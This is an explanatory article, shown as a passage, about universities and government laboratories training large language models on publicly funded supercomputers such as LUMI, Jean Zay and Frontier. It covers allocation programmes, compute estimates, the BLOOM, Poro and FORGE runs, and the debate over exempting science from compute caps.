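# Large language models trained on publicly funded scientific supercomputers

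## Public supercomputers, training compute and the proposed exemption for science

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, translate or write code. Companies train most of the largest ones in their own data centres. Since the early 2020s, university groups and government laboratories have also trained such models on public supercomputers, which are very large, mainly government-funded computers that researchers share by applying for time. LUMI in Finland, JUPITER in Germany, Alps in Switzerland, and Frontier and Aurora in the United States have all been used this way, although they were built mainly for climate, fusion and materials research. This double use has become an issue in AI policy because some proposals for slowing AI would limit the chips or computation used to develop it, and the people drafting those limits have to decide whether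 they cover scientific computing.

### Who pays for the machines and who gets time on them

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year. In November 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine came first, followed by El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora in the United States and JUPITER in Germany, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The three American machines are at national laboratories, of which the US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17. The DOE's Office of Science, which runs the computing centres that house Frontier and Aurora, has a budget of around $8 billion a year, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

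The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers with EU and national money, covers half the cost of the JUPITER supercomputer. The German federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each pay a quarter (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The European Commission had set the maximum budget at €500 million.

Researchers get time on these machines through grants called allocations, which the centres usually count in node-hours or GPU-hours. A node is one of the thousands of linked computers in the machine. Most of the machine's speed comes from accelerators, chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do many simple calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour. LUMI has four accelerators per node, so a node-hour there equals four GPU-hours.

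The main American route is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), a DOE programme that allocates up to 60% of the available time on Frontier and Aurora. In its call for 2027, INCITE expects to make awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine, for projects of one to three years. Universities, national laboratories, companies and federal agencies may apply, and applicants need not be American. An international panel ranks the proposals by scientific merit and likely impact, and staff at the computing centres judge whether the team's software can use the machine well. A company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. A second DOE programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, allocates another 10% to 30% of the time, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

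Language models qualify under these rules. The INCITE call lists AI campaigns alongside modelling and simulation. In *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026), an announcement from Oak Ridge's computing centre (OLCF), Michael Papka of Argonne National Laboratory mentions materials, energy technologies and "large-scale AI applications". Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory describes an INCITE award that gave Silvia Crivelli 200,000 node-hours on Frontier to develop clinical language models for public health surveillance.

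EuroHPC JU controls between 35% and 50% of the time on its machines, with the larger share on the more powerful ones. According to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, this time is free for European organisations that publish their results openly. Regular Access, one of several calls, gives a year's allocation after a committee of scientists and engineers has ranked the proposals. Extreme Scale Access is for the biggest jobs, on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER, and the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations tells applicants to allow up to six months for a decision.

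A newer call, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, is much faster. EuroHPC JU (2025) promises six months of access, starting within a month of the deadline, and lists large language models among the work the call supports. Europe also has AI Factories, which are support centres built around supercomputers suited to AI. When EuroHPC JU (2024) opened the competition to host them, it gave their aim as the "large-scale training and development of general-purpose AI models" by European scientists.

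### One chip, two kinds of arithmetic

A climate simulation divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates, step by step, how air and heat move between them. Each calculation rounds its result slightly, and over many steps the rounding errors can add up and make the answer inaccurate. Simulation codes therefore usually store each number in 64 bits, which *A Precision Emulation Approach* (2026) calls the norm in climate modelling, quantum chemistry and fluid dynamics.

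Training a language model is more forgiving. The procedure nudges billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, on the evidence of small samples of text. The samples are noisy anyway, so a little rounding in each nudge does limited harm, and 16 bits or fewer suffice for most of the work. *A differentiable software suite for accelerated simulation of turbulent flows* (2026) sets out what each format can hold:

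| Format | Exponent bits (range) | Significand bits (precision) | Relative precision | Largest and smallest values, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 11 | 52 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10^±308 |
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 10⁻⁷ | 10^±38 |
| 16-bit | 5 | 10 | 10⁻³ | 10^±4.5 |

Language model training usually relies on a variant called bfloat16, which keeps the range of the 32-bit format and gives up precision instead.

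Scientific simulation and language model training both consist of huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel, and both need fast memory and fast links between chips. A manufacturer can put circuits for 64-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on one accelerator and sell it to both markets. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) lists NVIDIA's H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 34 trillion in 64-bit, a ratio of 29 to 1.

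Whole supercomputers show the same gap in speed between number formats, so a speed figure means little without the format used. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists Frontier at 1.353 exaflops on the standard 64-bit test and 11.4 on a test that allows shorter numbers (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). Aurora scores 1.012 and 11.6.

Chip makers have lately given more and more of each chip to the short number formats. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD's MI355X performs 78.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and its MI455X only 5 trillion. It gives 40 trillion for NVIDIA's B200, 1.3 trillion for the B300 and 33 trillion for the Rubin chip. Scientific centres have little influence over these designs because AI companies buy far more hardware. The November 2026 TOP500 list had just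 27 new systems, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) connects this with demand from AI data centres.

Researchers disagree about whether such chips are adequate for science. Software can imitate 64-bit arithmetic by cutting each number into several short pieces, multiplying the pieces and adding up the products. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that with this technique scientific computing no longer depends on 64-bit hardware. Świrydowicz and colleagues disagree. They measured 47 workloads from eleven scientific applications and benchmarks, and concluded that the technique is worthwhile only for large, dense matrix multiplications, which they put at less than 10% of scientific computing. The technique also tripled the memory needed for their largest test. Świrydowicz and colleagues all work for AMD, which has an interest in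 how buyers value 64-bit speed, though their argument reflects worse on AMD's own MI455X than on NVIDIA's Rubin.

Whether simulation still needs true 64-bit circuits matters for any limit on AI chips. If it does, chipmakers may sell a separate scientific chip that an inspector could recognise. If imitating 64-bit arithmetic is good enough, laboratories and AI companies will keep buying the same chips.

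### Training a model across thousands of accelerators

Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, proceeds in steps. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The backward pass then calculates each parameter's gradient, which shows which way and how strongly to change the parameter to improve the predictions. A routine called the optimiser then makes the changes.

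Memory runs out first. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, who trained models on Aurora, count at least 16 bytes for every parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, in 16-bit form
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy, so that very small changes do not vanish in the rounding
- 8 bytes for the optimiser's records of earlier gradients

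At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs 112 gigabytes of memory. Aurora's software treats each half of an accelerator as a single device with 64 gigabytes. Engineers therefore have to split the model across devices, using a combination of methods.

Data parallelism places a copy of the model on each of several accelerators and gives each copy different text. At each training step, the copies combine their gradients so that they stay identical. To save memory, each accelerator can also store only part of the optimiser's state.

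Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer of the model so that several accelerators can work on one layer together. The accelerators must constantly exchange partial results, so they need very fast links.

Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers of a model to different groups of accelerators, and data passes from one group to the next. Some accelerators are idle until data reaches them.

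Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Expert parallelism places different experts on different accelerators.

*Scaling the pre-training of large language models* reports a test on LUMI in which Väinö Hatanpää of CSC, the Finnish centre that operates the machine, ran a model with 140 billion parameters on up to 768 nodes, which the software treats as 6,144 devices. Eight-way tensor parallelism and eight-way pipeline parallelism spread each copy of the model over 64 devices, leaving room for 96 copies. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy takes up 2,240 gigabytes, or 35 of the 64 gigabytes on each device. When Hatanpää went from 48 nodes to 768 on the same task, each accelerator kept 80% of its speed. A software bug prevented a run on the entire machine.

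A supercomputer has so many parts that something often breaks. To be able to restart, teams save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model and the optimiser's records. Vooturi and colleagues alternate between two checkpoint files, so that a crash during saving ruins only one, and they keep spare nodes to replace any that fail. Checkpoints are especially useful on a shared machine, where a team may have to stop a run and resume it days later.

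### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers that can have fractional parts. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways outsiders can estimate training compute.

The first counts the work that the model requires. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. Hence:

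**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Training a model with 10 billion parameters (10¹⁰) on 1 trillion tokens (10¹²) takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, those it uses for each token, count toward its training compute. Vooturi and colleagues trained two models on 4 trillion tokens each, one with 1.3 billion parameters in all and the other with 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion were active. Each run comes to about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. Using the full 6.9 billion in the formula would overstate the second run's compute more than fivefold.

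The other method starts from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation**

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the share of the chip's advertised speed that the run achieves, after time lost waiting for memory and other chips. Hatanpää measured 161.2 trillion operations a second on accelerators with a 16-bit peak of 383 trillion, which is a utilisation of 42%. At that rate, the round-number example above would take about 103,000 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on 1,000 accelerators.

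Many teams do not publish their utilisation. Sevilla and colleagues suggest assuming 30% for language models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. Assuming 40% when the true figure is 30% makes the compute estimate a third too high.

Two other mistakes cause larger errors. The first is using the peak speed for a different number format from the one used in the run. Using the 64-bit figure for an H100, for example, would make the result 29 times too small. The second is using the peak speed for the wrong hardware unit. Each LUMI accelerator appears to the software as two devices, so a team that counts device-hours reports twice as many hours as one that counts accelerator-hours, and each device has half the accelerator's peak speed.

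Regulators already use both methods. The European Commission (2025) sets them out in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, and providers' estimates must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land.

The hardware formula can also estimate how much training compute an allocation provides. If the nodes and utilisation were like those in the LUMI test, 2 million node-hours, the top of INCITE's usual range, would provide 8 million GPU-hours and about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to train the model in the round-number example 77 times.

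### How the question of an exemption arises

A compute cap is a limit, set by law or treaty, on how much compute can be used to train a model, how large a computer cluster can be, or how many AI chips can be made. Its advocates want to slow or halt the development of AI systems they consider dangerous, and chips and large clusters are easier to count than ideas or lines of code.

The three forms of cap would affect science differently. A limit on chip production would affect every buyer, including weather services and fusion laboratories, because they use the same accelerators as AI companies. A limit on cluster size would apply to a machine such as LUMI whether it was training a language model or simulating the climate. Such limits often use the H100-equivalent as their unit, which is the computing speed of one H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. LUMI has 2,978 nodes with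 four accelerators each, or 11,912 in all. Each accelerator performs 383 trillion operations a second, so together they amount to about 4,600 H100-equivalents.

A limit on training compute would not affect ordinary simulation, but it could restrict the growing number of scientists who train large models for their own field. The Genesis Mission, a DOE programme that began in November 2025, aims to bring AI into the department's research, including fusion and materials science. IFP notes that the programme's nuclear clean-up project includes plans to train foundation models, which are large models that users can adapt to many tasks.

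A science exemption would free scientific computing from some or all of a cap, but the exempt machines also train language models. DOE gives scientists time on its flagship supercomputers for both simulations and model training, and EuroHPC JU expressly invites work on general-purpose models. An exemption still seems a natural remedy because few people who worry about advanced AI object to better climate models, and governments are unlikely to give up machines that cost them hundreds of millions.

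## 2021–2025: BLOOM on Jean Zay and the Finnish models on LUMI

At the start of 2021, companies developed nearly all large language models. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues recount in *BLOOM* (2022) that the only other developer outside China was EleutherAI, a non-commercial group. Two projects then enabled academic researchers to train large language models on public supercomputers. In France, an international collaboration trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on the Jean Zay supercomputer. In Finland, a university group adapted BLOOM's software to LUMI and used it to train models for Finnish, which has fewer than 6 million native speakers.

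### BLOOM

BLOOM began in early 2021, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a Franco-American start-up, discussed the idea with GENCI, the French agency that owns Jean Zay, and with IDRIS, the national computing centre that runs it. They applied in February for 5 million GPU-hours, according to the timeline of BigScience, the collaboration that grew out of these talks. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) puts the value of the public grant at about €3 million. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and several hundred of them contributed to the model, its data or its tests. GENCI (2022) credits Hugging Face with coordinating the 30 working groups.

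The group collected 1.6 terabytes of text, or about 341 billion tokens, in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. While the model was training, other researchers published evidence that large models needed more text than developers had assumed, so the group added 25 billion tokens of repeated data, for a total of 366 billion.

In early experiments, the BLOOM team trained a 104-billion-parameter model on older NVIDIA V100 chips using an ordinary 16-bit number format. Training repeatedly broke down, probably because some values grew too large for the format to hold. The problem disappeared when the team moved to Jean Zay's newer A100 chips, which supported bfloat16, a format with a wider range.

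The final run used 384 A100 GPUs and lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022. One or two GPUs failed in a typical week. Spare nodes took over, and the team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so the failures caused little delay.

By the first formula in the previous section, the run took 6 × 176.2 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Le Scao and colleagues also report that it used 1,082,990 A100 hours. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations a second, those hours would have provided 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so average utilisation was about 32%. The team reported reaching half the peak speed in its fastest configuration. Using that 50% in the hardware formula would overestimate BLOOM's training compute by more than half.

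*Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, an announcement by CNRS, the French research organisation that IDRIS belongs to, puts the training at 5 million hours of computing. That is nearly five times the figure for the final run, but it matches the grant application, so it probably covers the whole project. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused only 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, and that trial runs, smaller models and tests caused the rest. A limit on training compute that counted only final runs would therefore miss much of the computing in a project like this one.

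GENCI and CNRS have since ordered a large extension to Jean Zay with NVIDIA H100s, which HPCwire (2024) described as a step towards "sovereign AI". Later French work on the machine has been smaller in scale and more national in focus. GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model centred on French, from a community led by the company LINAGORA.

### LUMI and the first Finnish models

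LUMI is in CSC's data centre in Kajaani, in northern Finland. EuroHPC JU paid half the cost and a consortium of European countries paid the other half, according to AMD, which made the accelerators. Sjöberg explains in *Developing an LLM using Finish with LUMI* that EuroHPC JU allocates half of the computing time and the consortium countries share the rest in proportion to their contributions. Up to 20% of the time can go to industry.

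LUMI's accelerator is AMD's MI250X, which has 128 gigabytes of memory. It consists of two processors in one package, each with direct access to half the memory, so software treats it as two devices. Most open-source training software at the time was written for NVIDIA chips, so the TurkuNLP group at the University of Turku, with help from AMD, converted BLOOM's training program to run on AMD chips.

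Its first results appeared in 2023. *FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen et al., 2023) describes seven models trained from scratch on Finnish alone, the largest with 13.3 billion parameters. The researchers came from the university, the National Library of Finland, Hugging Face and AMD.

Their main difficulty was a shortage of text, since less than 1% of the text in large web collections is Finnish. The team gathered 38 billion tokens from crawled web pages, news archives, discussion forums, Wikipedia and about 30,000 e-books from the National Library. They wanted to train on 300 billion, the amount OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so they repeated the text about eight times. The 13-billion-parameter model then scored lower than the 8-billion one. A large model trained repeatedly on the same text can start to memorise it instead of learning general patterns, and Luukkonen and colleagues suspected that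 this had happened. They estimated that about 10 billion parameters was the useful limit for a model trained only on Finnish.

The same team also tried continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on large amounts of new text. They took BLOOM, which had not officially included Finnish, trained it on a mixture of its original data and Finnish text, and called the result BLUUMI. On FIN-bench, a set of 3,919 questions in Finnish that the team had compiled, BLUUMI scored 12 to 18 percentage points higher than BLOOM, and its English did not measurably worsen. It also outscored every FinGPT model, but its 176 billion parameters made it expensive to run.

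### Poro 34B: the data

Poro (Finnish for "reindeer") was an attempt to get the benefit of several languages in a smaller model. TurkuNLP built it with Silo AI, a private company in Helsinki, and High Performance Language Technologies, a European research project. Training began in September 2023. According to *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2024), a model of this size needs around 700 billion tokens to make the best use of its training compute. Finnish could supply only a small part of that, a shortage that had also held FinGPT back. The rest would have to come from other languages and program code, in the hope that what the model learned from them would carry over to Finnish.

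The team wanted to publish its data, so it dropped the National Library's copyrighted texts. That left 32 billion tokens of Finnish. Earlier research by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found that repeated text loses value quickly after about four readings, and the team therefore stopped at four. The full mixture, from Silo AI's *Poro 34B Model Card*, came to 1 trillion tokens:

| Text | Tokens, billions | Share | Times read |
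|---|---|---|---|
| English web text and other sources | 541.7 | 54% | 1 |
| Program code | 315.4 | 32% | 1.5 |
| Finnish | 131.5 | 13% | 4 |
| English–Finnish sentence pairs | 8.0 | 0.8% | 1 |
| English books out of copyright | 4.5 | 0.5% | 1 |

The sentence pairs were meant to connect the two languages. The team turned each pair into two short documents, one with an instruction to translate into Finnish and the other into English.

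It also made its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Finnish builds words by adding endings, so a single noun has many forms. A tokenizer designed for English splits these into small fragments, which increases the computation needed to process a sentence.

### Poro 34B: the training run

Poro has 34.2 billion parameters in 54 layers. The team trained it on 128 LUMI nodes containing 512 MI250X accelerators, each of which appears to software as two devices, for a total of 1,024. Two-way tensor parallelism and four-way pipeline parallelism split each copy of the model across eight devices, so 128 copies ran in parallel.

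At 16 bytes per parameter, each copy of Poro would need 547 gigabytes of memory during training. Split across eight devices, that is 68 gigabytes per device, but each device has only 64. Poro's training software, which came from BLOOM, can reduce the memory needed per device by dividing the optimiser states among the copies.

Each of the 128 copies processed 16 samples of 2,048 tokens per training step. That made 4.2 million tokens per step, and the whole run took about 238,000 steps.

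Its training compute was:

**6 × 34.2 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP**

The run processed 174,378 tokens a second, so 1 trillion tokens would take 66 days, or about 816,000 GPU-hours, on 4% of LUMI's accelerators. Dividing the training compute by the GPU-hours gives 70 trillion useful operations a second per accelerator, only 18% of its peak speed. However, the team reports a total speed equivalent to 97 trillion operations a second per accelerator.

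Most of the difference comes from activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding many intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. This adds a second forward pass, which raises the work from 6 to about 8 operations per parameter and token without adding to what the model learns. An estimate based only on the GPU-hours and the usual assumption of 30% utilisation would be 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 64% too high. Poro's training was also slow by LUMI's later standards. Hatanpää reached 42% with newer software in the LUMI scaling test described earlier.

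### Poro 34B: the results

Poro was clearly the best Finnish model of its time on FIN-bench. CSC's *How LLM models are trained on LUMI* gives scores of 51% for FinGPT, 59% for BLUUMI and 66% for Poro, while the Poro paper gives 49.7% for the best FinGPT model. Poro overtook FinGPT after a tenth of its training, which included roughly 13 billion tokens of Finnish, compared with 300 billion for FinGPT. It also beat BLUUMI with a fifth of the parameters.

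Luukkonen and colleagues compared Poro with open models of similar size. The English column shows the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and the code column shows the average score on two tests of Python programming.

| Model | Finnish | English | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 66.3 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| FinGPT 8B | 49.7 | 31.5 | – |
| Llama 33B (Meta) | 53.4 | 60.0 | 37.7 |
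| MPT 30B | 53.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 42.6 | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| StarCoder (a model for programming) | 45.6 | 35.4 | 49.1 |

In English, Poro roughly matched MPT and Falcon, which were each trained on the same number of tokens, mostly English. Llama 33B, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scored nine points higher. In code, Poro beat the other general models, probably because a third of its training text was code.

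Llama 33B, which had seen hardly any Finnish, outscored the models trained only on Finnish. This casts doubt on the table's Finnish column. FIN-bench consists of multiple-choice questions, many translated from English, and some test arithmetic more than language. Luukkonen and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They had the models write texts to follow Finnish news headlines and thesis titles, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge which of two texts was better.

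In this test, Llama 33B won 2% or less of its comparisons with Poro. The 13-billion-parameter FinGPT model won 53% of the news comparisons with Poro, tied 13% and lost 34%. On academic titles, it won 50% and Poro won 40%. The paper calls the two models roughly equal, though FinGPT won more often in both categories. Training on English and code made Poro much better at answering questions, but Poro did not write better Finnish than a model less than half its size. This may be because FinGPT was trained on more than twice as much Finnish text, counting repetitions.

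Poro's most surprising success was in translation, where a model from a university group and a mid-sized company matched the best commercial systems. On 100 test sentences from English into Finnish, it scored 37.6 on a measure of overlap with human translations, against 37.3 for Google Translate and 35.3 for GPT-4. From Finnish into English, it scored 39.8 and GPT-4 scored 40.2. Its lead over GPT-4 into Finnish is uncertain, because GPT-4 scored 37.5 when the team repeated that test themselves. The test sentences were also short, and Poro had trained on 8 billion tokens of translated sentences.

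Poro was not at the frontier of AI even in 2024. Luukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as a reason why releasing the model created no new kinds of risk.

### From Viking to Poro 2

Viking extended the Poro approach to the other Nordic languages. AMD's *Viking 7B/13B/33B* describes three models, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of Danish, English, Finnish, Icelandic, Norwegian, Swedish and code. The runs used up to 1,024 accelerators, twice as many as Poro's. Training the largest model took about 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 33 billion × 2 trillion), nearly the same as BLOOM two years before.

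The Finnish group then stopped training models from scratch. For Poro 2, released in June 2025, it used LUMI to continue pretraining two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Llama has open weights, meaning anyone may download and run the models, subject to Meta's licence.

Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Pretraining*, say the main reason to adapt a strong existing model is that it takes a fraction of the compute needed to build one. They adapted several models to Finnish and found that the best predictor of success was how good the model already was in English. Strong English models such as Llama 3.1 8B ended up better at Finnish than weaker models designed for many languages. This gave groups with limited allocations a second reason to start from Meta's model, since they could not produce a base model as strong themselves.

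Continued pretraining can degrade a model's existing abilities. In the first trials, 70% of the text was Finnish. After 50 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model had gained about 6 points in Finnish and lost about 10 in English, with the biggest losses in mathematics. Replacing the small share of code with English mathematical text largely prevented the losses in mathematics, and even improved mathematics in Finnish. Repeating the Finnish text had been essential for Poro 34B but brought no reliable benefit here, so the team used it once. The final mixture of 165 billion tokens was 30% Finnish, 30% English, 30% code and 10% mathematics.

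The larger model has 70.55 billion parameters, according to AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Instruct Model Card*, so training it on 165 billion tokens took 6 × 70.55 billion × 165 billion ≈ 7.0 × 10²² FLOP. This is a third of the compute used for Poro 34B, a model half the size, but it excludes the compute Meta had already used to train Llama.

| Average score | Llama 3.1 8B | Poro 2 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Poro 2 70B |
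|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 39.2 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 64.2 |
| English | 67.0 | 61.5 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Code, solved within ten tries | 53.7 | 48.2 | 73.2 | 64.6 |

Zosa and colleagues report that the smaller model lost only 1 point in English, but that figure excludes mathematics. Its score on an English-language mathematics test fell from 78 to 55. Both models became worse at programming. The team did not know what text Meta had used, so it could not include each kind in the right proportion.

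The team then post-trained both models, teaching them to follow instructions. The gains in Finnish were larger at this stage. The 70-billion-parameter Poro 2 averaged 63.5 on Finnish tests of conversation and instruction-following, against 57.2 for Llama 3.3, Meta's newer model of the same size. The team used Poro 34B to translate the English instructions into Finnish, and Llama 3.3 wrote most of the answers that Poro 2 learned from.

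Poro 2 has replaced the earlier Finnish models as the base for new work. AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long*, from 2026, presents an 8-billion-parameter version that can take in 131,072 tokens at once instead of 8,192. The largest runs in the series compare as follows:

| Model | Released | Parameters, billions | Tokens, billions | Training compute, FLOP |
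|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176.2 | 366 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| FinGPT 13B | 2023 | 13.3 | 300 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Poro 34B | 2024 | 34.2 | 1,000 | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| Viking 33B | 2024 | 33 | 2,000 | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| Poro 2 70B, continued pretraining only | 2025 | 70.55 | 165 | 7.0 × 10²² |

### Companies on public machines

CNRS called BLOOM a "public-private partnership", and the description fits the Finnish models even better. CSC provided free computing time for Poro and Viking, the university contributed data and expertise, and Silo AI contributed engineers. The models were released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use them commercially, including Silo AI, which later offered Viking to customers through Google Cloud.

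AMD (2024) announced in July that it would buy Silo AI for about $665 million in cash. In the same release, Pekka Manninen, a director at CSC, called the company "a pioneer in scaling large language model training on LUMI". AMD completed the purchase on 12 August 2024. The American chip company thus acquired experience that Silo AI had gained partly on a public machine. AMD had its own interest in the work from the start, since each model trained successfully on LUMI was evidence that customers could do without NVIDIA.

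The collaboration continued on LUMI after the sale. Staff of AMD Silo AI developed Poro 2 there with TurkuNLP, and AMD Silo AI's *Llama Poro 2 Long Base* acknowledges CSC's computing time. The work has also begun to spread to private hardware. AMD's *Enabling Language-specific Reasoning in Multilingual Models with Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments on both LUMI and a private cluster of 128 newer accelerators.

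The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), an American non-profit, planned to train a 70-billion-parameter model called OLMo on LUMI with AMD and CSC. The model was expected in early 2024. In February 2024, AI2 released four smaller models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. LUMI supplied part of the computing capacity, and the cloud company Databricks was among the other partners. AI2 published the full training data and code along with the parameters.

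### Open science, small languages and independence

The people behind these projects gave three main reasons for using public machines. One was open science, since most companies kept their models closed and outsiders could not study how they worked. BigScience addressed this problem well with BLOOM by publishing the parameters, the training program, a catalogue of the data and the log of what went wrong during the run. Poro 34B came with its data and with intermediate versions saved every 100 billion tokens, so that researchers could follow how its abilities developed.

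Later models in the series were less open. According to the European Open Source AI Index, exact details of Viking's training data had not yet been published. Poro 2's developers published their recipe, code and post-training data, but nobody outside Meta can reconstruct the training of the Llama model it is built on. Llama's licence also restricts what users may do with the model. Full openness is harder for small languages. FinGPT's team used copyrighted library books because there was so little other good Finnish text, which meant that no one could repeat the work without the library's help.

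The case for small languages has stronger support. Before FinGPT, the best Finnish model scored 38.5% on FIN-bench, and Poro 34B raised this to 66% within about a year. The gain from such work shrinks, though, as company models improve. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 60 on the Finnish tests before it was adapted, and continued pretraining added only 4 points, compared with almost 11 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Public projects may therefore be most useful to people who need a small model they can run on their own hardware. Silo AI's *Viking 7B* (2024) also claims that Viking is "sensitive to local values and cultures", which is harder to test than grammar or arithmetic.

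Independence from large technology firms has been the hardest aim to meet. BLOOM, FinGPT, Poro 34B and Viking were not built on a company's model, but Poro 2 is built on one from Meta and depends on Meta for much of its post-training data. Its lead developer now belongs to AMD, which also made LUMI's chips. However, Meta cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, and the Finnish group still has the skills and software to train its own.

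Other projects have not given up on training from scratch. They include the Swiss model Apertus and OpenEuroLLM, which aims to build open models for Europe's languages and counts Silo AI's co-founder Peter Sarlin among its leaders. In May 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced an award of 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI over one year. That allocation would provide about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP at the useful speed of the Poro run, or about 8.7 × 10²³ at the 42% utilisation of Hatanpää's test. This is enough to train Poro 34B roughly two to four times, or to repeat BLOOM's training once or twice.

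## 2023–2026: Frontier, Aurora and the AuroraGPT project

American national laboratories began working on language models at about the same time as the Finnish group, on much larger machines. Researchers ran short tests of models with up to a trillion parameters on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and on Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The models these projects trained in full had at most 22 billion parameters, and the largest of those runs used less than half as much compute as Poro 34B.

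### FORGE: models trained on scientific papers

Frontier has the same AMD accelerators as LUMI, four to a node, and software again treats each one as two devices. Yin, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *FORGE*, released thirteen models that they had trained on scientific text. Their sources included open-access papers, the preprint server arXiv and 6 million abstracts from the Scopus database. Six of the models had 1.44 billion parameters and covered one field each, from materials science (15 billion tokens) to social science (90 billion). The largest had 22.4 billion parameters and trained on 257 billion tokens from all fields:

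**6 × 22.4 billion × 257 billion ≈ 3.5 × 10²² FLOP**

This is a sixth of the compute used to train Poro 34B. *FORGE*, from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, reports a speed of 261,000 tokens a second on 128 nodes. At that speed, the run takes 11.4 days, or 35,000 node-hours, while INCITE awards usually start at 500,000 node-hours. The accelerators do useful work at 18% of their peak speed, the same as in Poro's run.

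The abstract of *FORGE* (2023) describes its models as equal to or better than comparable ones of the time. Their output was still rough, with small words missing from the sample text that Yin and colleagues published with the models, as in "there has been much interest the use of such materials".

Oak Ridge also uses FORGE as one of the benchmarks to compare systems for OLCF-6, the project to buy its next supercomputer. The benchmark measures how many tokens a system processes per second while training the largest FORGE model.

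### Trillion-parameter tests on Frontier

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) looked for the fastest way to spread much larger models across Frontier. They calculated that training takes 14 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 14 terabytes, the memory of 28 Frontier nodes. Like the Finnish group, they first converted training software written for NVIDIA chips to run on AMD chips.

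They then had to decide how to divide the model. They kept tensor parallelism within single nodes, where the links are fastest, and kept the pipelines busy with many small batches at once. For the 175-billion-parameter model, a search program tried combinations of settings in jobs of up to 20 minutes. Many crashed for lack of memory, though fewer did so as the search went on. The results were:

| Parameters | Devices per copy of the model | Speed per device, trillion operations a second | Share of peak speed | Devices in the largest test |
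|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | – | 73.5 | 38.4% | – |
| 175 billion | 64 | 69.2 | 36.1% | 1,024 |
| 1 trillion | 512 | 61.2 | 32.0% | 3,072 |

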